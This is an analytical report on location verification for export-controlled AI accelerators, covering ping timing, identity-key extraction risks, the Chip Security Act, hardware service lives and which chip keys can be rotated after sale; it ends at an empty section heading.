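# How long hardened location verification can hold on an AI chip

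## How an AI chip proves where it is

An accelerator is a processor built for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced accelerators, and a company that wants to ship them abroad needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The license determines who may buy an accelerator, but officials have much less idea where it is a year later, once a reseller or smuggler has moved it. Location verification is a proposed way to find out. The accelerator gives a distant server evidence of its rough position, which the server can check without trusting the accelerator's owner.

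Several techniques could supply such evidence, but most fail against an owner who wants to cheat. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the main candidates. GPS is the most precise, accurate to between 3 and 100 meters, but an owner can fake its signals for as little as $200, and reception inside a data center is unreliable. Locating a chip from nearby cell towers or wifi routers is accurate to between 50 and 500 meters, but it relies on insecure public infrastructure and would typically require at least an antenna on the chip. Timing is far less precise (10 km at best, 1,000 km at worst) but much harder to fake.

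### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification bounds an accelerator's distance from landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places, by timing its signed replies. The landmark sends the accelerator a challenge, which is a long random number, and starts a clock. The accelerator signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock, confirms that the signature is valid, and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

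Light in glass fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so if t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the distance d between landmark and accelerator obeys

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t kilometers.

A reply that arrives after 10 ms can have crossed at most 2,000 km of fiber, or 1,000 km each way. If the landmark is in Singapore, a 10 ms reply places the accelerator within a circle that includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. That circle is too large to show which building the accelerator is in, but small enough to rule out China, because even Hainan, the Chinese island province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A 25 ms reply would not rule out China, because a 2,500 km circle reaches Hainan. With a second landmark elsewhere, the accelerator must lie where the two circles overlap.

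Delays can only make the circle larger, whether they come from a congested router or from the time the accelerator spends computing the signature. An owner can therefore make an accelerator look farther away than it is, which doesn't help a smuggler, but cannot make it look nearer. The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes fiber, however. Radio signals travel at close to 300 km per millisecond, so the strict limit for a 10 ms reply is 1,500 km, which is still short of Hainan. Some verifiers try to shrink the circle by subtracting the delays typical of ordinary internet traffic. IAPS warn that an adversary could use dark fiber, private cable free of other people's traffic, to get replies back faster than such a verifier expects. That would make these tighter estimates wrong but would not affect the plain formula above, which already assumes an uncongested cable.

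The random challenge stops the owner from having the accelerator sign answers in advance for a computer near the landmark to replay. The signature stops that computer from making up answers itself. The remaining way to cheat is to relay the challenge. A computer at the approved site in Singapore passes it to an accelerator in Shenzhen, then passes the signature back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the detour adds at least 26 ms over fiber, and timing the reply reveals the delay.

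IAPS judged that software-only location verification was feasible on chips in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They also thought it would probably deter most adversaries from trying to hide a chip's location, but that moderately and highly advanced ones could still manipulate it.

### The key behind the signature

The signature is useful only if the landmark can identify the chip that made it. Each accelerator has an identity key, a unique private signing key that the manufacturer fixes in the chip at the factory. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to produce one. The landmark also has to confirm that the public key belongs to a real accelerator and not to another device, such as a laptop. For this it relies on a certificate, a signed document that binds a public key to a chip or service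 and usually has an expiry date. The manufacturer signs the accelerator's certificate directly, or signs the certificate of an intermediary that does. This chain of certificates ends in a key that the landmark already trusts.

The chip can use the same machinery to attest to more than its identity. In an attestation, it signs a statement about its identity and its firmware, the low-level code it loads at startup. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the purpose of attestation as confirming that hardware "is what it claims to be", that its firmware is the right version and that its configuration is correct. Firmware also matters for location, because a flaw in the code that handles the identity key may let an attacker reach the key without any work on the silicon.

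Key extraction means obtaining a chip's private key, which lets another device impersonate the chip. Suppose a smuggler buys an accelerator licensed for a data center in Singapore, copies its identity key onto an ordinary computer there, and ships the accelerator to Shenzhen. When the landmark sends its challenge to the Singapore address, the computer signs it and replies within a millisecond. The signature is valid because it depends on the key and the message, and it doesn't show which machine computed it. The certificate is also genuine. The verifier therefore records the accelerator as being in Singapore while it trains models 2,600 km away.

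Timing cannot reveal a copied key, because it measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. More landmarks or a better clock would only locate the impostor more exactly. Concluding that the accelerator is near Singapore because the key is near Singapore requires assuming that the key exists in only one place, which the ping cannot test. A central registry of chips, which IAPS recommends alongside the pings, would make cheating at scale more laborious, because each copied key covers for only one accelerator. It would not expose a single copy, which behaves just as the honest chip would. An inspector who counted the chips in the data center would discover the cheating at once.

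Proponents tend to describe the chip's private key as impossible to extract. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper co-written by a vendor, describes a chip that signs its challenge with a "unique, unextractable, private key", producing a signature that "cannot be forged". The signature is unforgeable if the key cannot be extracted, but whether it can be extracted depends on who is trying, with what equipment and for how many years.

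### What Nvidia's design covers

Nvidia has published a partial answer in a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, though its subject is confidential computing, a set of features that prevent the operator of rented hardware from reading or altering the work a customer runs on it. An on-chip root of trust, the part whose integrity the rest of the design assumes, checks a key "fused onto the GPU" to establish that the GPU is genuine. The hardware also rejects firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature.

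The white paper's threat model covers software attacks, cryptographic attacks, "basic physical attacks", replay of old data, and software rollback, where an attacker reinstalls an older version with known flaws. Denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. The only physical attack described in any detail is reading the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server, which engineers routinely do with bus analyzers when they debug hardware. Nvidia's defense is to encrypt everything that enters or leaves the GPU. The stated goal is that interposers, devices inserted on connections such as the PCIe bus, "cannot leak data or code".

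Nertney and Mandakolathur do not define "sophisticated". Laboratory techniques range widely, from clipping a probe onto a bus to opening the package and working on the silicon itself, and the white paper does not specify where in that range Nvidia's protection stops. The phrase very likely puts a well-equipped attack on the bare chip out of scope, though, so Nvidia's published position is weaker than "unextractable".

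That exclusion is reasonable for confidential computing, where the threat is a cloud operator snooping on a customer, and an operator who starts dismantling GPUs has a lot to lose. In location verification, the excluded attack is the most worrying one because the suspect is the owner, who has the accelerator in hand and can take it apart in private. The owner also has as long as the hardware remains worth using, which may be five years or more for a data-center accelerator.

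Denial of service also means something different here, because the owner can stop the pings by pulling out a cable, and no key can prevent that. The verifier can only treat silence as suspicious, which works as long as few honest accelerators go silent.

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a bill tracker. The bill would make the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies export. Exporters might never have to use ping-based verification, because the options also include on-site audits and periodic legal attestations, in which a company signs a statement that all its chips are accounted for.

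Industry's view of feasibility has shifted, at least in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By November Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, had told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

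On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server data and communications latency as ways to establish location, but according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not specified how audits will check geography. TecnoAndroid also reports that the tool's cryptographic attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper accelerators, the H100's generation,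 can run the tool without attestation.

The Act was close to passage in early December 2026 but not yet law. Citing unnamed sources, Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put it in the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had made minimal changes, and she expected the package within days. Early December news coverage mentioned neither a released text nor a vote.

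Within a year of enactment, the Chip Security Act would have the Secretary require mechanisms that allow reliable verification, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who disclaims any legal experience, quotes this wording from the committee text. The standard therefore reflects the state of the art on that day. If the President signs the bill in December 2026, an accelerator exported in early 2028 may meet a standard that was already a year old, and it could still be running in 2033.

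The closest thing to upkeep in the Act is a cycle of reviews. The full text is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version Representative Huizenga (2026) offered for the House defense bill in June, and its wording closely tracks the clauses Rehman quotes. The Secretary would assess possible improvements within two years of enactment and then annually for three more. Each assessment would have to weigh how easily someone could tamper with the methods and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. The Secretary could then require better mechanisms within a further two years, but only "at the time the product is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", so the new requirement would never apply to an accelerator that stays in its rack. Huizenga's version also doesn't direct the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, so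 a ping would probably rely on the identity keys already in today's designs.

Both versions provide for reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after reasonable time to "verify or repair" it. The committee text requires this reporting rule, while under Huizenga's version the Secretary "may" include it. A copied key would trigger no report under either version, because the check would still pass. Neither the clauses that Rehman quotes nor Huizenga's full text requires anyone to renew certificates, replace keys or patch firmware on chips already installed, though Commerce could perhaps add such duties by regulation. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expected the government to need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031 to write rules, process licenses, find unlicensed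 exporters and prepare reports.

An accelerator that leaves the factory with one identity key may have to keep using it to answer challenges into the 2030s. The law requires one test of the method, with further checks mainly when a chip changes hands or crosses a border. Each signed answer is reliable only while nobody has copied the key, nobody can forge the signature without it, and the certificates behind it remain valid.

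## How many years the protection has to last

An identity key has to stay secret for as long as the accelerator's location matters. The starting point is service life, the years from installation to retirement. Estimates range from one year to nine, partly because people measure different things. Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the purchase price in its accounts, while physical life is how long the hardware works. For export control, it also matters how long a government would object to the accelerator being in the wrong country.

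### Accounting life

Listed companies publish the number of years over which they depreciate their equipment. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all lengthened this period for servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, also uses six years. Meta extended the period for most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025. It had previously been four to five years, according to Hudson Labs, which extracts data from company filings.

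In January 2025, a year after extending the useful life of its servers to six years, Amazon went back to five for some of its servers and networking equipment, which added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. It also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet quotes the filing, in which Amazon attributes both changes to faster technology development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning".

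Companies have a reason to prefer a long useful life, because it lowers the yearly depreciation charge and raises reported profit. Meta's extension cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income (Feeley 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper 2026) quotes a prominent critic who calls such extensions one of the "common frauds of the modern era" and expects the industry to understate depreciation by $176 billion over three years. Cooper does not find the useful lives unreasonable, but he objects that US accounting rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately.

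Brightman, another critic, counts an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, operating cost and cost of capital (Fortune, 2026). He thinks AI hardware reaches that point well before the five or six years used in the accounts. His test is sensible for deciding whether to buy an accelerator, but it is a poor guide to when the owner will switch it off, because the purchase price has already been spent. An owner does better to keep an installed accelerator running as long as it earns more than its electricity and floor space cost.

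Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, gives rental prices and running costs for Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. Amazon's cloud launched it at $4.10 an hour in 2020. It now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year, and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. If the rent kept falling at that rate and the running cost stayed the same, the A100 would cover its running cost for another five to seven years, until at least 2031. That extrapolation is crude, because a data center short of power might remove its A100s sooner to make room for chips that earn more per watt. It would probably sell them, though, and a verifier would then have more to worry about than if they had stayed in the rack.

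### Physical life

The shortest estimates of physical life seem to come from one anonymous source. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats a claim by an unnamed AI architect at Google that data-center GPUs under heavy use last one to three years. It also cites Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who says that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its in-house accelerators, still run at 100% utilization. Vahdat is the more credible source because he speaks on the record about a fleet he is responsible for, though Google rents out TPUs and benefits if customers think they last.

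Some older measurements support a short life. The 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses that record to assume that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year. But the GPUs that Oak Ridge installed in 2017 as replacements lasted significantly longer, so a weak early batch probably explains at least part of Titan's short average life.

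Newer accelerators fail much less often. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,056 GPUs. Its operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, which Zeoli converts to annual rates of 0.36% and 0.82%. At 0.82% a year, about 95% of H100s would still work after six years. With only two replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, but even at 3%, more than 80% would still work after six years. A more serious limitation is that Delta's longest record covers less than two and a half years, and average utilization was only 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, so the data can't show how an accelerator holds up in its sixth year of heavy use.

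People also quote a 9% annual failure rate for H100s, which comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, and faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 of them. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, and that most memory errors clear after a restart. He also cites Oak Ridge's later experience running 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them logged a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. This figure covers only one kind of fault, but it includes the later years missing from Delta's record.

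### Old accelerators still at work

Cloud companies tend to retire accelerators that still work. By Zeoli's count, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, Microsoft's Azure dropped the V100 after eight, and both had dropped the K80 after about seven. Nvidia's CUDA programming software ended support for the V100's generation in August 2025, also after eight years. Some accelerators will therefore spend their last working years without new software from their manufacturer.

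At least some A100s will run for longer. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer said the company had just signed an A100 contract that extends into 2029, nine years after the chip's introduction. He said that a typical contract lasts five years and that older Nvidia generations remained largely sold out. CoreWeave has an interest in making old hardware sound valuable, and he conceded that only a "very limited part" of its fleet was coming up for renewal. The A100 contract shows that one customer wants the chip until 2029, but not that most A100s will still have customers then.

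H100 prices support the same conclusion. Zeoli reports that one-year rental contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then climbed to $2.35 by March 2026. According to Feeley, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after writing them off.

If the current shortage of computing power ended, owners would retire old accelerators sooner. theCUBE Research also expects Nvidia's faster releases to pull accounting lives back towards five years. SiliconANGLE (2025), in an earlier version of the same analysis, still rejects a life of two to three years, because accelerators bought to train models can later be used for inference, which means running trained models.

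How long an accelerator matters for export control is partly a political choice. The United States restricted sales of the A100 to China in October 2022, two years after its launch, and it can lift the restriction on any model that newer ones have made unimportant. Until it does, commercial demand is probably the best guide to how long a chip matters. If customers with access to newer chips still want A100s in 2029, a buyer who cannot legally get newer chips will want A100s at least as much.

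### Adding the years before and during sales

Service life is only the last part of the time that a security design has to survive. The manufacturer has to freeze the design before production, so the protections in the silicon are already some years old at the first sale. Sales then run for years, and the last unit sold begins its own service life after the first has been running for some time. If F is the number of years from freeze to first sale, S the years of sales, and L the service life of the last unit, then

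time from first sale to last retirement = S + L

time from design freeze to last retirement = F + S + L.

If a chip first goes on sale two years after its design is frozen, sells for two years, and each unit is used for six, the protection has to hold for eight years from first sale and ten from the freeze. A manufacturer that froze a design at the start of 2027 would sell the first unit in 2029 and the last in 2031, and the last unit would go out of use in 2037.

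Both totals matter because different weaknesses start to build up at different times. An attacker can usually get the chip only once it is on sale, and what they learn from an early unit may also work on one sold two years later. The signature algorithm and the defenses against known attacks date from the freeze, so they have the full ten years to become outdated.

Six years is the common accounting figure. The table below shows the totals for other estimates, with F and S kept at two years each.

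| Service life of last unit | Where the figure comes from | Years from first sale | Years from design freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Upper end of the anonymous claim that BGR repeats | 5 | 7 |
| 5 years | Amazon's shortened accounting life | 7 | 9 |
| 6 years | Accounting life at Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave | 8 | 10 |
| 8 years | Google's oldest TPUs in full use, according to Vahdat | 10 | 12 |

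Even if the last unit ran for only one year, the low end of the anonymous claim, the design would have to hold for five years from the freeze. The dispute over depreciation therefore matters less here than it does to investors. The cloud retirements Zeoli lists are a rough check on the middle rows. He measures from each chip's launch, so his figures of seven to nine years include the sales period, and they are close to the eight years in the worked example.

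The two-year figures for F and S are assumptions. Two years of sales is probably low, since the H100 went on sale in late 2022 and companies were still buying it new in 2024. Each extra year of sales adds a year to both totals.

Some proposed designs are sized for a fixed lifetime. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small circuits on each accelerator that stop it working unless an authorizer keeps sending fresh licenses. The public keys for checking those licenses are part of the circuit layout, so they are set when the design is frozen. Petrie assumes five years of use throughout. One variant records each daily license by permanently writing one bit of memory, and it has 2,000 bits, enough for about five and a half years. An accelerator used through the end of its ninth year would need nearly 3,300.

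Another variant uses no cryptography, and its protection weakens gradually. Each circuit shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each license reveals 50 of them. Petrie calculates that after five years and about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at worst half the secret and would need roughly 2^25 guesses to fake a license, which takes about a year at one guess per second. If his worst case continued at the same rate for nine years, the eavesdropper would know 90% of the secret. About five of a license's 50 bits would then be unknown, and guessing them would take 2^5 tries, or 32 seconds. Petrie could fix this by adding more bits, but only before the freeze, so the service life has to be estimated before then.

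### How other industries set a term

Makers of smartcards, payment terminals and passports also hand protected chips to people they can't supervise, and the rules for these products set time limits. The European Union's scheme for certifying security products, EUCC, builds on Common Criteria, an international security evaluation standard long used for smartcards. Under Implementing Regulation 2024/482, which governs the scheme, a certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer term. The manufacturer can ask for a reassessment of whether the unchanged product still withstands current attacks. If it does, the certification body can issue a new certificate with a later end date. If the certificate lapses, the manufacturer can no longer sell the chip as certified, but cards already in use keep working.

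The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded, approves payment terminals against a numbered version of its requirements. All approvals under a version expire on the same date, roughly a decade after the version came out, so a terminal approved seven years into that decade gets only about three years. Expiry generally stops merchants from buying new units of the model. They can usually keep using terminals they already have until a later date set by each card company, when they have to replace them. Because these limits depend on the age of the requirements, continued sales of a model cannot keep an old design in use indefinitely.

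Passports come closest to the ten-year figure, since many countries issue them to adults for ten years. The issuing country signs the data on each passport's chip. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets passport standards, plans the certificates for those signatures with the same kind of sum as the one above. It recommends that a country use its top-level signing key for three to five years and keep the matching certificate valid for 13 to 15, long enough to cover the last passport issued under it. When a passport expires, border officers stop accepting it, and its replacement has a new chip. An accelerator has no expiry date, so an old identity key stays in use until the owner retires the hardware or the verifier rejects the key.

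## Which keys on an accelerator can be replaced after sale

How long an accelerator's protection lasts depends partly on which keys someone can replace while the hardware stays in its rack. Engineers call this key rotation, whether it happens on schedule or after a compromise.

An accelerator depends on keys in its silicon, in software, and on the manufacturer's computers. The table lists them roughly from most permanent to most easily changed.

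| Key | Who can replace it after sale | How | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key in the chip's fuses | Nobody | No method exists | Can answer as that one chip until verifiers reject the key |
| Hash of the firmware signing key, also in fuses | The manufacturer, if the design includes spare keys | Firmware burns a fuse that retires the old key | Nothing from the hash itself. The matching private key would sign malicious firmware for every chip of the design |
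| Keys derived from the firmware | The owner, by installing an update that the manufacturer has signed | The chip computes new keys when it restarts | Can answer as that one chip until verifiers reject the old firmware |
| Identity added by the owner | The owner | Burns a random value into spare fuses, or installs a new certificate | Can answer as that one chip to verifiers that trust the owner's certificate |
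| Session keys | The chip and the server it sits in | They run a new handshake | Can read or alter one session's data |
| Manufacturer's certificate authorities | The manufacturer, though verifiers must install any new root | Issues new certificates and distributes them with software | Can certify any number of devices that never existed |
| Manufacturer's status servers | The manufacturer | Changes the key on its own servers | Can report a revoked chip as good |

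Four of the seven rows describe keys that can be replaced without any special provision in the chip. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a chip usually uses its one irreplaceable key to prove that a new key is its own.

### Keys in the fuses

Nvidia stores the H100's identity key in fuses, which change state once and never change back, so no update can replace it. Much of what outsiders know about the chip's keys comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the design from Nvidia's patents and talks, its open-source driver code, and experiments on the chip.

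The sources disagree about which part of the chip can read that key. In Nvidia's patents, only SEC2, a small security processor, has access to it, but an Nvidia talk suggests that a different one, the Foundation Security Processor, produces the attestation reports. Gu and colleagues point out that the difference doesn't affect users of confidential computing. But it could matter for location verification, because a firmware flaw in whichever processor can read the key might expose it.

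A chip runs only firmware signed with the manufacturer's firmware signing key. The chip checks the signature before any of the owner's software runs, so it needs a permanent record of which key to trust. On Hopper and Blackwell, the Foundation Security Processor finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

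Designers usually save space by fusing only a hash of the public key, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with a different key. The firmware file carries the full key, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with its fuses. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver passes the chip one piece of firmware with its hash, its signature and a public key, which fits this arrangement. They could only speculate that the key for SEC2's firmware is in the hardware or in one-time-programmable memory.

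Some designs allow a change of signing key. The first version of Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for use inside larger chips, supports four elliptic-curve signing keys from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can retire three of them, one at a time, by setting fuse bits, and still release firmware with the fourth. It has to generate all four before it fuses the chip and store the spares where a thief who steals the first cannot also reach them.

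The private half of a firmware signing key never leaves the manufacturer, so a thief would have to break in there to steal it. A thief would have good reason to try, because a stolen key allows a class break, an attack that works on every chip of the same design once someone has developed it. In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, and two of the company's code-signing certificates leaked with their private keys. The certificates were for Windows drivers, not GPU firmware. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to sign malware.

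### Keys that change with the firmware

Firmware flaws are much more common than thefts of a manufacturer's signing key. Chip designers plan for them by making some keys depend on the firmware version, so that a security update also produces a new key. AMD's server processors are a clear example. They sign their attestations with a versioned chip endorsement key, or VCEK, and in outline the scheme works like this:

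1. AMD burns a random secret S, different for each processor, into the chip.
2. Each firmware release carries a security version number v, which AMD raises when it fixes a vulnerability.
3. At startup the chip computes a signing key K(v) = F(S, v), where F is a one-way function. Someone who knows K(v) cannot work backwards to S.
4. AMD can compute the same key without the chip, and issues a certificate that names the processor and its version.
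5. The verifier checks the signature against that certificate and decides whether version v is recent enough.

Suppose a flaw in version 5 lets an attacker copy K(5). AMD fixes the flaw in version 6, and an updated chip starts signing with K(6). The attacker cannot compute K(6) from K(5), so the copied key becomes useless once verifiers stop accepting version 5. This repair works only if the chip lets the flawed code handle only the derived key, not S.

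The verifier has to enforce the change, because a hostile owner can leave version 5 installed. The verifier would set a date after which it no longer accepts that version. Honest owners then have to update in time, and some will have good reasons to delay. For example, a data center may not want to restart thousands of accelerators during a training run.

AMD builds F as a chain of hashes, so K(5) is a hash of K(6), and so on up to the highest version number the design allows. New firmware can therefore produce the older keys, but old firmware can't produce the newer ones. This lets a cloud company install an update first and switch to the new certificates later. A leak of K(6) also exposes K(5), but that does little harm if verifiers have already stopped accepting version 5.

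None of this helps if the attacker reads out S. F and the version numbers are not secret, so anyone who knows S can compute K(6) on a laptop, and K(7) when version 7 comes out. AMD's server would still certify each new key, because the real processor would use the same one. In 2021, researchers in Berlin physically attacked AMD's security processor and then derived valid endorsement keys for firmware versions of their choosing.

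Intel's equivalent is the provisioning certification key, which depends on a fused secret, the version of the processor's microcode and the version of a small piece of Intel software. Intel keeps a copy of the fused secret, so it can certify a new key without contacting the processor. This makes updates easier, but a thief could steal Intel's database of secrets instead of attacking chips one at a time. Nvidia appears not to keep such copies, at least for its server components, and says each component's identity key is held only by that component.

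The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard from the Trusted Computing Group, uses a hash of the firmware instead of a version number. Code that can never change combines the chip's secret with a hash of the first piece of changeable firmware and passes the result to that firmware. The firmware then combines that result with a hash of the next piece, and so on up the layers. Each layer gets its own key, and a change in any layer changes every key above it.

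Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the layered certificates in BlueField-3, a processor that handles networking in data centers. Nvidia issues the certificates for the lower layers, and the chip creates two more each time it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The private key for the last certificate signs the attestation.

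The H100 works similarly. According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the chip measures certain security fuses at startup, after loading and authenticating its first changeable firmware, and derives an attestation key from the measurements. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. The verifier checks that the firmware hash in this certificate matches the one in the attestation report, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists this check among the verifier's results. A thief who has copied an attestation key from flawed firmware therefore cannot pass it off as belonging to the fixed version, because the key's certificate contains the flawed firmware's hash.

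Version numbers show which of two versions is newer, but hashes don't, so a verifier needs a list of acceptable hashes. Nvidia publishes signed reference files for this purpose, and its verifier looks up the file for the version listed in the report. As long as Nvidia leaves the file for a flawed version in place and the verifier sets no minimum version of its own, a stolen key from that version will probably still pass verification.

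The identity key is a larger weakness in this scheme. Someone who extracts it can create an attestation key and sign a certificate claiming any firmware hash, without contacting Nvidia.

### Counters that stop old firmware from returning

Nvidia's signature on a flawed firmware release remains valid after the fix comes out. An owner could update a chip, satisfy the verifier, and then reinstall the old version to exploit its flaw. If that flaw exposes the identity key, or lets someone use the key to sign a false certificate, rejecting the old firmware's attestations doesn't solve the problem.

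Designers use a one-way counter in the chip, called an anti-rollback counter, to stop older, flawed firmware from running again. The boot code compares the security version number in the firmware file with the counter and does not start the firmware if its number is lower. A new release raises the counter once it is running properly.

The counter can run out because it usually consists of fuses, and designers burn one more at each step. Ordinary binary counting wouldn't work because going from seven (0111) to eight (1000) turns three ones back into zeros, and burnt fuses can't be reset. Caliptra's first version has 32 fuses for its first changeable firmware and 128 for the firmware that runs after it.

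Over the eight years between first sale and last retirement in the worked example above, 32 steps allow four security updates a year and 128 allow sixteen. That should be enough if the manufacturer uses a step only to fix a serious flaw. A manufacturer that used one for every routine release could run out well before the hardware retires. It could still publish firmware, but the chip would accept both a flawed release and its replacement, because they would carry the same version number. Keys that depend on the version number would also stop changing.

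Updates are probably more likely to run out than fuses. If firmware fixes stop as early as CUDA support did for the V100's generation, the counter will stop advancing while some of the hardware is still in use. The owner also controls when the counter advances, because it does so only after someone installs an update. A verifier can reject an accelerator with old firmware, but it cannot advance the counter remotely.

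### Secrets that an owner adds later

A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-center hardware, lets data-center operators add a second identity to a device so that they don't have to rely on the manufacturer's keys forever. Its contributors come from AMD, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia. When a device arrives, the operator checks it against the manufacturer's certificate, then issues its own certificate for one of the device's keys. From then on, the operator's verifiers rely on the operator's root key. If someone later steals the manufacturer's certificate-signing keys, the operator can still trust the devices it has already enrolled, because it needed to trust the manufacturer only on the day of enrollment.

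Caliptra also lets the owner change the key itself. It derives a second identity key from the fused secret and a random value called field entropy, which the owner can burn into spare fuses when the device arrives. A thief who copied the fused secret at the factory or in transit cannot compute this second key, because the random value did not exist at the time.

This protects an honest owner from everyone who handled the chip earlier. But location verification has to guard against the owner, who would choose the random value and run the authority that issues the certificate. A dishonest owner could issue a valid certificate to an ordinary computer in Singapore. A verifier that accepted the owner's certificate alone would therefore be relying on the owner's honesty about where the chip is.

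Someone other than the owner, such as an inspector, could instead burn in the second secret when the accelerator is installed, and a government or the manufacturer could issue the certificate. Any copy of the first secret made before installation would then be useless. But both secrets would be in the chip's fuses, so an owner who later manages to read one could probably read the other with the same equipment.

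The verifier could also send a new secret over the network every year. This fails once someone has copied the identity key, because the impostor can receive the new secret too. To get the secret into the right chip, an inspector would have to find the chip in the data center, which would already verify its location.

The Open Compute Project draft also distinguishes between revoking a certificate and deactivating it. Revocation means telling verifiers to stop trusting a key or certificate. Deactivation happens automatically when an input to the key, such as the firmware, changes, because the chip computes a different key and the old certificate no longer matches. The old certificate works again if the input returns to its earlier value, so an owner who can reinstall old firmware can bring back an old identity. The scheme therefore still needs a revocation list or an anti-rollback counter.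 The draft leaves revocation out of its scope, and its chapters on installing and requesting certificates still contain placeholders.

Nvidia's BlueField-3 and newer ConnectX-9 network card accept customers' certificates alongside Nvidia's own. Nvidia does not allow this on its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that attest to other components in its servers (Nvidia, 2026).

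### Session keys

An H100 in confidential-computing mode also creates temporary keys to encrypt its exchanges with the server. The two sides run a handshake that produces one shared secret. According to Gu and colleagues, they then derive at least 44 keys from it: six for one of the chip's processors, six for another, and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out.

Replacing these keys should be routine, but support has had gaps. Release notes from August 2025 list key rotation as unsupported for single Blackwell GPUs and for a mode that protects eight Hopper GPUs working together (Nvidia, 2025). In the Hopper mode, a customer who wants new keys has to shut down the virtual machine and start another.

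A stolen session key matters to the customer whose data passes over the connection, but it has little bearing on location verification, because it decrypts only one session's traffic and cannot be used to sign a challenge from a landmark.

### When the certificates expire

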